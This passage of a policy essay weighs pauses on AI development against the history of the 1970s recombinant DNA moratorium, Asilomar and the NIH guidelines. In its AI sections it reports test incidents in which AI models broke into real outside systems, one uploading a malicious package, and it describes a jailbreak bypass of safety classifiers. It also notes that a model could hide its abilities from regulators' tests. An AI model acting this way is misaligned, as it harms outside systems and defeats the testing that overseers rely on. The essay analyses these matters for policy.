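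Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried about the opposite outcome. In *The possibility of an indefinite pause*, he divides past moratoria on technologies into those that governments or scientists quickly lifted and those that became indefinite bans. He puts the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research in the first group. According to Alexander's summary, one of Barnett's examples of the second is the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. Manheim wasn't convinced that a policy would stay in place once everyone agreed that it had become irrelevant. Alexander was less sure, noting that people a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California had effectively banned building houses.

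The 2025 statement's condition for lifting the prohibition could easily make it indefinite. Because the statement requires "broad scientific consensus", a sizeable minority of scientists could keep the prohibition in force. It also requires public support, so the public could keep the prohibition in force whatever experiments show. Supporters can reply that this is appropriate if a mistake would kill everyone, but they should then defend the proposal as a possibly permanent ban and not rely on the appeal of a temporary one.

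### Losing ground to rivals

The companies and countries that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. Belrose predicted that the least cautious researchers would move to laboratories in countries without a pause, that those countries would encourage them, and that illegal laboratories at home would rent computing power abroad. The pause would then give the lead to people who take more risks.

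Manheim replied that arms control has worked better than this suggests. Several countries built nuclear weapons, but some treaties limited them, and more countries would have built them without international cooperation. He also mentioned the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. He thought that even treaties that fail at their main aim usually do some good. After the debate, he conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because a country could give up nuclear weapons and still have a modern economy, while advanced AI may be useful in almost every industry.

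The objection became more specific after the 2025 statement. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute said the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that a state may choose to pause out of self-interest. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose *C*. The chance of losing control is 15% if the winner raced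 and zero if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and does so more when both states are confident about what superintelligence requires.

If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × *L* − 1.

*L* is the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. *B* measures the advantage of racing and equals 0.15/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. If the rival is racing, the state should still pause when

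*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (eᴮ − 1) × *L* − 1.

The next table applies these formulas to two evenly matched states, so *L* is one half.

| Assumptions | *C* at which a state pauses if its rival does | *C* at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

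In the first row, both states race if they think catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If that ratio is above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so diplomacy and inspection decide the outcome. Evenly matched rivals are the most tempted to race, but a large gap can also prevent a joint pause. If the frontrunner would win nine times in ten and *C* is 2, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races, because racing is its only chance to get ahead. The laggard joins the pause only if *C* is at least about 3.7.

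Anyone who thinks superintelligence might cause human extinction will put *C* far above these thresholds, so in the model racing isn't always the selfish choice. The paper argues that governments increasingly think this way, citing the open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Those show concern, but a government can found a testing institute without giving up any of its lead. The paper itself says there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

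The most important assumption is that pausing makes the eventual winner's system perfectly safe. In this model, a mutual pause still ends with one state building superintelligence, but only after the safety research has succeeded. The model assumes that success, so it can't show that a pause would produce the research. If a pause slowed a state down without making its system safer, no value of *C* would justify it. The model also leaves out the choice to continue more carefully, and it treats each country as a single player. According to the paper, adding more countries would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain.

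A narrow exclusion gives up much less to a rival than a broad pause does, so one company or country can adopt one alone. It also restrains the rival less. For instance, Anthropic's refusal to supply its models for two military uses does not bind other companies.

### Harm before deployment

A ban on one use of a model leaves the model in existence, and its developer can keep running it. This is the best argument for restricting more than specific uses, and events in 2026 gave it considerable support.

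Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Other developers had similar accidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

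A ban on selling AI for hacking wouldn't have prevented these break-ins, because no customer was involved. Mythos 5 was already tightly restricted to vetted organisations. A limit at the level of GPT-4 would have prevented the break-ins if governments had imposed it in 2023 and kept it, since nobody would have trained the models. But a pause on further training that began in the summer of 2026 would have come too late, because the models already existed. It would have given researchers even more reason to test them.

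A narrow rule can address this hazard if it covers what developers do in their own laboratories. For example, a regulator could forbid hacking tests on any machine with a route to the internet. But the companies evidently already meant to keep their models offline, so the rule would help only if an independent inspector checked the equipment before each test. Biologists handle dangerous viruses in much the same way, with physical containment and inspections.

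A narrow rule is harder to write for models that are dangerous to run at all. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe anyone can safely release the companies' strongest internal models. These internal models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

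Keeping a model internal would be about as complete a ban on deployment as possible, since the model would have no outside users. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If so, supporters of a broad pause are right that a hold sometimes has to apply before deployment. This doesn't show that a pause should cover every large model, because a rule could apply only to those that tests have found dangerous.

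### Release to selected users first

A company can also give a few trusted users access to a new model before offering it to everyone. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme that controlled access, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

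The purpose was to let defenders fix software before attackers had an equally capable model. In its first update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that its partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model.

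Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly.

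Outside experts were sceptical of these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. After about five months, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. The ledger listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard reported 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

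The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed has stayed large. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 fixes, or about 12%. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's count that month as only 217. That count can't include every flaw the partners fixed in their own products, since Mozilla alone fixed 271. Nobody outside the programme seems to know the total number of fixes.

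The restriction ended quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations to the project and had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how soon the release followed the original restriction in April.

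Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor each Fable 5 conversation, and when they detect a request about hacking, or almost anything in biology and chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted security teams can use Mythos 5, which has no such block on cybersecurity work. Anthropic in effect replaced a hold on a whole model with a hold on a few of its uses, enforced by software and with an exemption for defenders. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company sorted the vetted users into three tiers of access in October.

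These nine weeks are good evidence that a hold can bring forward safety research. Anthropic had said in April that general release depended on new safeguards. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also paid outsiders to attack the classifiers, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

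However, the same company set the release condition, did the research and judged the result, and it had a large commercial interest in a favourable answer. The condition also covered only the safeguards. The programme's public purpose was to repair other people's software, and that work had barely begun when the restriction ended. The unfinished repairs matter less while Fable 5's classifiers work, but those classifiers don't restrict rival models, and on 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

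### Pauses triggered by a measured capability

Developers or governments can also agree in advance to stop when tests find that an AI has a particular ability, such as breaking into computers or copying itself onto them. Alexander describes the ideal version as a "surgical pause". It would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and end just before rivals caught up. The leading developer could do this without anyone else's agreement, and nobody would give up anything until tests found the ability.

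Nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how far behind the rivals are, so supporters of a pause recommend pausing early and assuming a small lead. Anthropic could have kept its restriction much longer, even on a cautious estimate of its lead. It ended the restriction after nine weeks, though by its own forecast rivals were at least six months behind. A few more months would have given maintainers time for more repairs, but would also have kept a very useful model from everyone else.

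A trigger is also only as reliable as its test. A system that can recognise when regulators are testing it and hide its abilities will pass, and people who expect this tend to prefer a total stop. Testing carries risks too, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, because testers have to let a model attempt the dangerous act to find out whether it can do it.

A dispute in June 2026 shows what happens when people haven't agreed on what to measure. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern and argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

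Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker public models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

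The 18-day hold produced a safeguard quickly, probably because the company could not sell its best model until the government was satisfied. But if Anthropic's account is right, the safeguard closed a gap that gave attackers nothing new, and it also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. The government appears to have acted because a bypass existed, when it should have asked how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do.

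Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures at once in the most severe cases, and it will give government testers earlier access to new models. The draft doesn't set a score at which anyone must stop training.

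## Laboratory tests under the recombinant DNA hold

In the 1970s, molecular biologists agreed to stop some of their own recombinant DNA experiments. To find out whether the experiments were dangerous, they had to do some of them, just as testers have to let an AI model try to hack to find out whether it can. The hold applied to research, with no product to withdraw, and its strict form lasted only seven months. The rules that replaced it lasted much longer, and under them biologists produced two substantial pieces of safety research. They bred bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, and they tested whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect mice.

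Gene splicing moves DNA from one species into the cells of another. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual method. Many bacteria carry plasmids, which are small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A biologist extracts the plasmids and cuts them open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular sequences. The biologist cuts up the DNA of another species, such as a frog, in a similar way. When the two are mixed, some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. Bacteria that take up these recombinant loops copy them whenever they divide. The foreign DNA usually amounts to less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own, but the bacterium may make the protein that the foreign gene encodes, which is how bacteria came to produce insulin.

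### The letter of July 1974

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Fredrickson reports that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and that Berg postponed the experiment that autumn. In 1972 a newly isolated restriction enzyme made splicing DNA much easier. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 heard how two researchers had used it to join plasmids. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

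In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was making new plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group also advised scientists to think carefully before splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because animal cells contain sequences that also occur in some tumour viruses, but did not ask them to stop this work.

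One of the signers wrote in the annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1976) that the group was afraid someone would engineer bacteria to resist every known antibiotic, or would put tumour-virus genes into bacteria that multiply in people.

The letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee. Its first job would be to oversee a programme of experiments to evaluate the hazards. It would also develop ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. The signers proposed an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that they were worried about potential rather than demonstrated risks, since hardly any data existed.

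The signers named the missing research and an agency to run it, which many holds don't do. But that agency, NIH, didn't set up the committee until October 1974, and the committee first met the day after the international meeting ended the hold.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The planned meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre from 24 to 27 February 1975. No one had started the hazard-testing programme, but the scientists at the meeting had some evidence about the risks. Two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. The strain came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had been kept in laboratories ever since. The experiments suggested a low risk that it would pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. A working group had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous,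 but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to take this in.

On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the pause. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in the past six months. Mostly the mood had changed. On the last morning the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner proposed a vote on a short statement that work should continue with safeguards and that "the pause is over". An overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people then voted against the organisers' full recommendations, among them Watson, who wanted fewer restrictions.

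The hold ended before anyone had properly evaluated the hazards or built an adequate barrier. The scientists agreed to match the precautions to their best guess about the risk, and to adjust both as they learned more. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
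| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | DNA from frogs or insects, in the safest host available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters and air pressure below that outside; weakened bacteria as hosts | DNA from mammals or from animal viruses |
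| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested weakened hosts | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to more drugs |

The statement kept a narrower hold, deferring experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, and with more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

NIH's new advisory committee adopted these recommendations as interim rules and spent the rest of 1975 drafting permanent ones. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director that July, held a public hearing on the draft and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They turned Asilomar's levels into four grades of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. They also prohibited some experiments entirely. The guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors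 (NIH 1976). Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies did not have to follow them.

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson explains why he didn't first complete the environmental impact statement that federal law might have required. Scientists were losing their commitment to the Asilomar agreements, and critics in several communities were threatening to obtain local rules or bans. A voluntary hold among colleagues had worked well for a few months, but after sixteen months of voluntary restraint he did not think he could rely on it much longer.

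### Bacteria designed to die

The 1974 letter had said the deferral could end once scientists either measured the hazard or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. The second was quicker. Brenner led a session at Asilomar on biological containment, which means doing experiments in organisms that cannot live outside the laboratory. Air locks fail if someone leaves a door open or carries bacteria out on a sleeve, but escaped bacteria are much less of a problem if they cannot survive there. That night a group of specialists in phages (viruses that infect bacteria and can carry foreign DNA into them) designed a safer one.

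The best-known weakened bacteria came from Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama. In response to the 1974 letter, Curtiss stopped the type 1 experiments he was already doing and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum that argued for stricter limits in some respects. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that he then proposed at Asilomar to turn the standard laboratory strain into a variety that would quickly destroy itself outside the lab, and that he volunteered to make it.

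His method was to remove abilities that a bacterium needs in the wild. According to Talbot, the changes biologists made to K-12 included making it dependent on nutrients that the laboratory supplies but that hardly occur in nature, and making it sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids of the gut. A bacterium might still regain a lost ability through a chance mutation. *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, a patent on the strains, therefore recommends deleting a stretch of DNA, or making two separate mutations that disable the same function. If one cell in ten million reverses each mutation, and the two reversals are independent, only about one in 100 trillion will reverse both.

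To get EK2 status for a strain, a scientist had to send NIH data on its survival, which the advisory committee then reviewed. The standard was that no more than one cell in 100 million should perpetuate the spliced DNA under conditions resembling the natural environment. EK3 status also required confirmation in animals. Walls and filters were still necessary with EK2 strains, because a dense 10-litre culture contains roughly 10 trillion bacteria. If all of it escaped, a strain that just met the standard could leave about 100,000 survivors.

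A workshop in December 1975 concluded that suitable strains would be ready soon, but Curtiss did not apply for a patent on his until 27 September 1976, 19 months after Asilomar. During those months the moderate-risk experiments in the table were legal in principle, though many had to wait for a host that did not yet exist. This gave people a strong reason to make one, and NIH planned contracts to pay for the work.

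Biological containment is the clearest research result of the episode. Other biologists might eventually have bred self-destructing bacteria, but before 1974 few had reason to, because they thought of K-12 as convenient rather than dangerous. The idea remained in use after the controversy ended. *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, from a later version of the NIH rules, extends the categories to hosts other than *E. coli* and still requires data before they are certified.

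It is less certain how much safety the new strains added. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss himself came to regard experiments with ordinary K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules. If he was right, the bacterium he spent more than a year weakening was already weak enough to use safely. But he could not have been sure of that in 1975, so the work was still a reasonable precaution.

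### The polyoma tests

NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin set out to measure the hazard, which was the first way of ending the deferral. They wanted to know whether splicing a tumour virus's DNA into gut bacteria would give the virus a new way to infect animals. If it did, a laboratory worker who swallowed a few of the bacteria might carry a source of cancer in the gut for years.

The researchers chose polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice but isn't known to make people ill. It is related to SV40, the virus in Berg's cancelled experiment. Polyoma infects mice very easily, and an infected mouse makes antibodies that a blood test can detect even if no tumour grows. The researchers could therefore compare spliced viral DNA with the virus itself in the animal that the virus infects best.

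But the test was a type 2 experiment, one of the kinds that scientists had agreed to defer. Under the guidelines it needed an EK2 host and, as planned, a P4 laboratory, where scientists work through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. Few such laboratories existed. Time's *Doomsday* described two that were almost ready in 1977. One was a trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH campus, where "worst case" experiments with tumour viruses were due to start that summer. The other was at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where NIH was converting disused germ-warfare laboratories.

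On 31 May 1977 a lawyer in Maryland, acting for an infant who lived near Fort Detrick, asked a federal court to stop the experiments there. Environmental Law Reporter's *Mack v. Califano* (1978) gives the arguments. The plaintiff said that even a minuscule escape would threaten life and health, and that NIH's own guidelines prohibited such work. The government answered that the plaintiff's experts had assumed the researchers would use a common strain of *E. coli*, but the researchers would use one that could not survive passage through an animal's gut. In July the two sides agreed to wait until NIH had finished its environmental impact statement. On 23 February 1978 the judge refused to block the tests. He found that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the risks, and that none of the sworn statements showed that harm was likely. He also noted that an injunction would delay important scientific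 information.

The case took almost nine months, though some of that time may not have mattered because the Fort Detrick laboratories might not have been ready any sooner. People had gone to court to stop the very experiment designed to test whether their fears were justified. But local residents had a reasonable objection, since they would bear the risk of an accident while scientists all over the world would benefit from the results.

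The NIH team published its results in two papers in *Science* in March 1979. Live bacteria carrying polyoma DNA did not infect the mice. The researchers had also put the DNA into phage, and phage carrying two copies caused some infections when injected, but they were at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma itself. None of the spliced material infected mice by mouth, the route most relevant to the original fear.

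The number of copies matters because polyoma's DNA is a closed loop. A biologist has to cut the loop open to splice in a single copy, and a mouse cell then has no easy way to rebuild it. Two copies joined end to end contain an unbroken genome that spans the join, and the cell can release it as a complete loop, so the double copies were the more severe test.

### The European test and the limits of both

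European scientists ran a similar experiment. John Tooze, a former executive director of the European Molecular Biology Organization, recalled for the organization that he and his colleagues worried that unjustified fears would lead to rules that made research nearly impossible. They worked with the British biologist Ken Murray to put polyoma DNA into *E. coli*, give the bacteria to mice and watch for polyoma infection. Murray did the work under strict containment at Porton Down, Britain's military research centre, and the group published it in *Nature*.

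Tooze thought that splicing was the safest way to study a dangerous virus, and that the traditional method, working with tubes full of the virus itself, was the most dangerous. Whole virus particles have evolved to infect animals, while a fragment of viral DNA, or even all of it, has much more trouble getting out of a bacterium and into an animal cell. The American results support him, at least for polyoma. If he was right, the guidelines ranked the dangers in the wrong order, since they required more protection for the spliced DNA than many laboratories used for whole viruses.

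But both tests covered only a small part of what people had worried about in 1974. They used one virus and one species of bacterium. They showed nothing about type 1 experiments, because antibiotic resistance and toxins do harm without any virus reaching an animal cell. They also could not show what spliced microbes might do in soil or rivers over many years.

The critics' most serious objection was to the choice of bacterium. The science historian Susan Wright found the transcript of a 1976 NIH meeting at which virologists planned the American test, and *Grist* summarised her findings. Several speakers seemed to accept that bacteria able to thrive in the animals would make a better scientific test, but they worried about how an alarming result would look. "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology," one of them said. They chose weakened bacteria. Some animals became infected, and no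 major journal ever published this. The *Grist* article concludes from this that the scientists rigged the test and then hid the bad news.

The second charge is wrong, because the *Science* papers report the infections from injected phage and how weak they were. The first charge is partly right. The tests show that weakened bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA are very unlikely to infect an animal. They provide much less evidence about a vigorous gut bacterium with the same DNA, so "worst case" was a poor name for them. But the guidelines allowed only weakened strains as hosts, which ruled out the experiment the critics wanted. Working scientists would also be using weakened strains, so the weaker test was the relevant one for deciding what they should be allowed to do.

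The transcript shows why a hold needs independent testers. Rowe served on the committee that advised on the rules, and the results of his own experiment might lead to those rules being relaxed. The speakers at the meeting were planning a safety test while thinking about how quickly they could get back to work.

### What changed the rules

The results were reassuring, but they came too late to have been the main reason for relaxing the guidelines.

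| Date | Evidence | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | | NIH issues the guidelines |
| June 1977 | Falmouth workshop on *E. coli* K-12 | |
| September 1977 | | NIH publishes a first draft of looser rules |
| Early 1978 | Ascot workshop on viruses | |
| February 1978 | Court allows the polyoma tests | |
| July 1978 | | NIH publishes a second draft |
| 2 January 1979 | | Looser rules take effect |
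| March 1979 | Polyoma results appear in *Science* | |
| September 1979 | | NIH adopts a formal plan for testing hazards |

NIH proposed looser rules five months before the court allowed the tests to go ahead. Officials may have heard early results before they approved the final rules in December 1978, but by then they had already settled on loosening them.

The Falmouth workshop, held in Massachusetts in June 1977, had more influence. Experts there combined old and new information about K-12 and agreed that it was harmless and that adding spliced DNA could not make it cause disease. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive in the gut, compete with the bacteria already there, do damage and spread to other people. K-12 had lost many of these abilities, and one extra gene would not restore them. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* had used similar reasoning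 in February 1977 to argue that few bacteria can cause disease. None of this information required a P4 laboratory, and much of it was available before Asilomar. Fredrickson regrets that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines hadn't consulted more experts on infection.

The Falmouth meeting left the question of viruses open. In December 1977, Tooze went to Washington and told an NIH hearing that the agency's virus rules were nonsense. NIH then proposed a joint workshop, which met at Ascot in England early the next year. Experts there accepted that viral DNA was safer inside *E. coli* than in the virus, and Tooze called this a turning point. He had wanted the rules relaxed all along, but Fredrickson also says that further meetings of experts on viruses and plant diseases led to changes in the draft. The virus rules thus changed largely because of the argument about viral DNA, which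 the polyoma tests later confirmed.

A third kind of evidence was that more than 250 recombinant DNA studies, carried out by about the end of 1977, had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. Some of the scientists who had asked for the pause now described their earlier fears as exaggerated. The safety record makes frequent accidents very unlikely, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters and no evidence about cancers that take decades to appear. If every study had an independent 1.2% chance of causing visible harm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 250 studies. The studies also took place under containment, so they couldn't show directly that containment was unnecessary.

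The Falmouth meeting probably mattered most, and the Ascot meeting played the same role for viruses. Experience from the 250 studies made both meetings' conclusions easier to accept. Those studies were possible only because the Asilomar conference ended the hold without making the whole field wait for conclusive tests.

The polyoma tests had more effect on later events. Talbot writes that NIH revised the rules about every three months after December 1978, exempting more and more experiments, and that risk-assessment experiments provided part of the scientific support for these changes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported that the congressional Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that the early fears were largely ill-founded, though some risk remained.

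The first thing the 1974 letter asked NIH's committee to oversee was a formal programme of hazard testing. That programme had no plan until September 1979, more than five years after the letter and eight months after the rules had been relaxed.

### Forbidding the tests that would end a hold

In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson complained that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Scientists could learn whether some experiments were dangerous only by doing them, but the rules barred those experiments because they might be dangerous. Fogelman (1987), in *Regulating Biotechnology Research*, describes the same problem for experiments that release altered organisms outdoors. Research on dangerous influenza viruses later raised it again.

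The paradox was real, but it affected less of the research than Fredrickson's complaint suggests. The question that did most to change the rules was whether K-12 could become an epidemic germ, and bacteriologists could study that without splicing DNA. Anderson and Smith had done so before Asilomar. The paradox applied mainly to the virus question, which could be studied only by putting viral DNA into bacteria and giving the bacteria to animals.

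The guidelines allowed the polyoma tests under the highest containment, but the process was very slow. The researchers needed a certified host, a new kind of laboratory and finally a judge's permission, and more than four and a half years passed between the letter and the published results. NIH could have avoided much of this delay by treating hazard tests as urgent from the start. It could have built one P4 laboratory specifically for them in 1975 and prepared the environmental statement for the polyoma experiment first.

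Fredrickson also complained about procedure. The guidelines clearly needed changing within six months of their release in 1976. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had never written down how it would make them. Scientists had to get approval from NIH headquarters for changes to projects already under way. When the advisory committee began a revision in January 1977, opponents of the research attacked the process as much as the content. NIH held one hearing that December, and the health department held another the following September, where officials went through 170 letters. Congress considered at least a dozen bills to regulate the research during this period, but none passed. Fredrickson says the rules stayed almost unchanged for thirty months.

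In April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared, the Federation of American Scientists had already described a group of scientists who supported them but feared that they would harden into regulations that were hard to amend. Britain avoided some of this trouble because its scientists began with minimum rules and let an expert body develop them case by case, while the Americans wrote a long code covering everything in advance.

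In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, doubted that Asilomar and the committee together had set the research back by more than two or three years. He thought the caution was at least partly a prudent response to what people knew at the time. He agreed that the main mistake was the lack of a procedure for revising the rules, and that their initial strictness mattered less.

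The two men disagree less than it first appears. Fredrickson's thirty months fall within Walters's estimate, which was an upper limit on the delay to the whole field. Fredrickson was also concerned about the delay in measuring the risk, which kept the other restrictions in place longer. The field still made progress in these years, when scientists spliced genes for insulin and growth hormone into bacteria. If Walters is right, the seven-month hold did little harm, and most of the harm came from rules that nobody had the authority to change quickly.

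When NIH finally issued its revision, it included a procedure for making further changes. Anyone could propose a change. NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, where the committee would discuss it in public and vote. Having a one-page procedure like this in 1976 might have saved more time than any experiment could.

### Who took part in the decision

Critics objected from the beginning that the people who wanted to do the research were making the decisions about it. Berg himself had chosen the participants at Asilomar. On the third day someone handed out an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The molecular biologists and bacterial geneticists who wrote it did not believe their profession could regulate the work wisely on its own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a way to take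 part. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that Harvard researchers held $528,627 in NIH grants for recombinant DNA work at the start of that year, and Stanford's biochemists held $1,439,676. It argued that scientists with so much funding and reputation to lose could not be expected to put the public first. These interests help explain why so many scientists wanted the hold to end after seven months with so little new evidence. They do not explain why scientists proposed the hold, since Berg's own department at Stanford was among those with the most to lose.

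The meeting also lacked relevant expertise. Anderson asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, regretted the absence of ecologists with a global point of view. With more specialists in infectious disease, the Falmouth conclusions might have come two years earlier. If so, a broader meeting would have produced looser rules, which most of the critics were not hoping for.

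NIH gradually included a wider range of people in the process. Its advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists, and added a professor of government and an ethicist in 1976. The December 1978 revision enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar fields. Each university's safety committee had to include at least two people from outside the university.

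Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, made the boldest attempt to involve the public. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research there and appointed a review board. According to Talbot, its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

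## Field trials during Britain's hold on genetically modified crops

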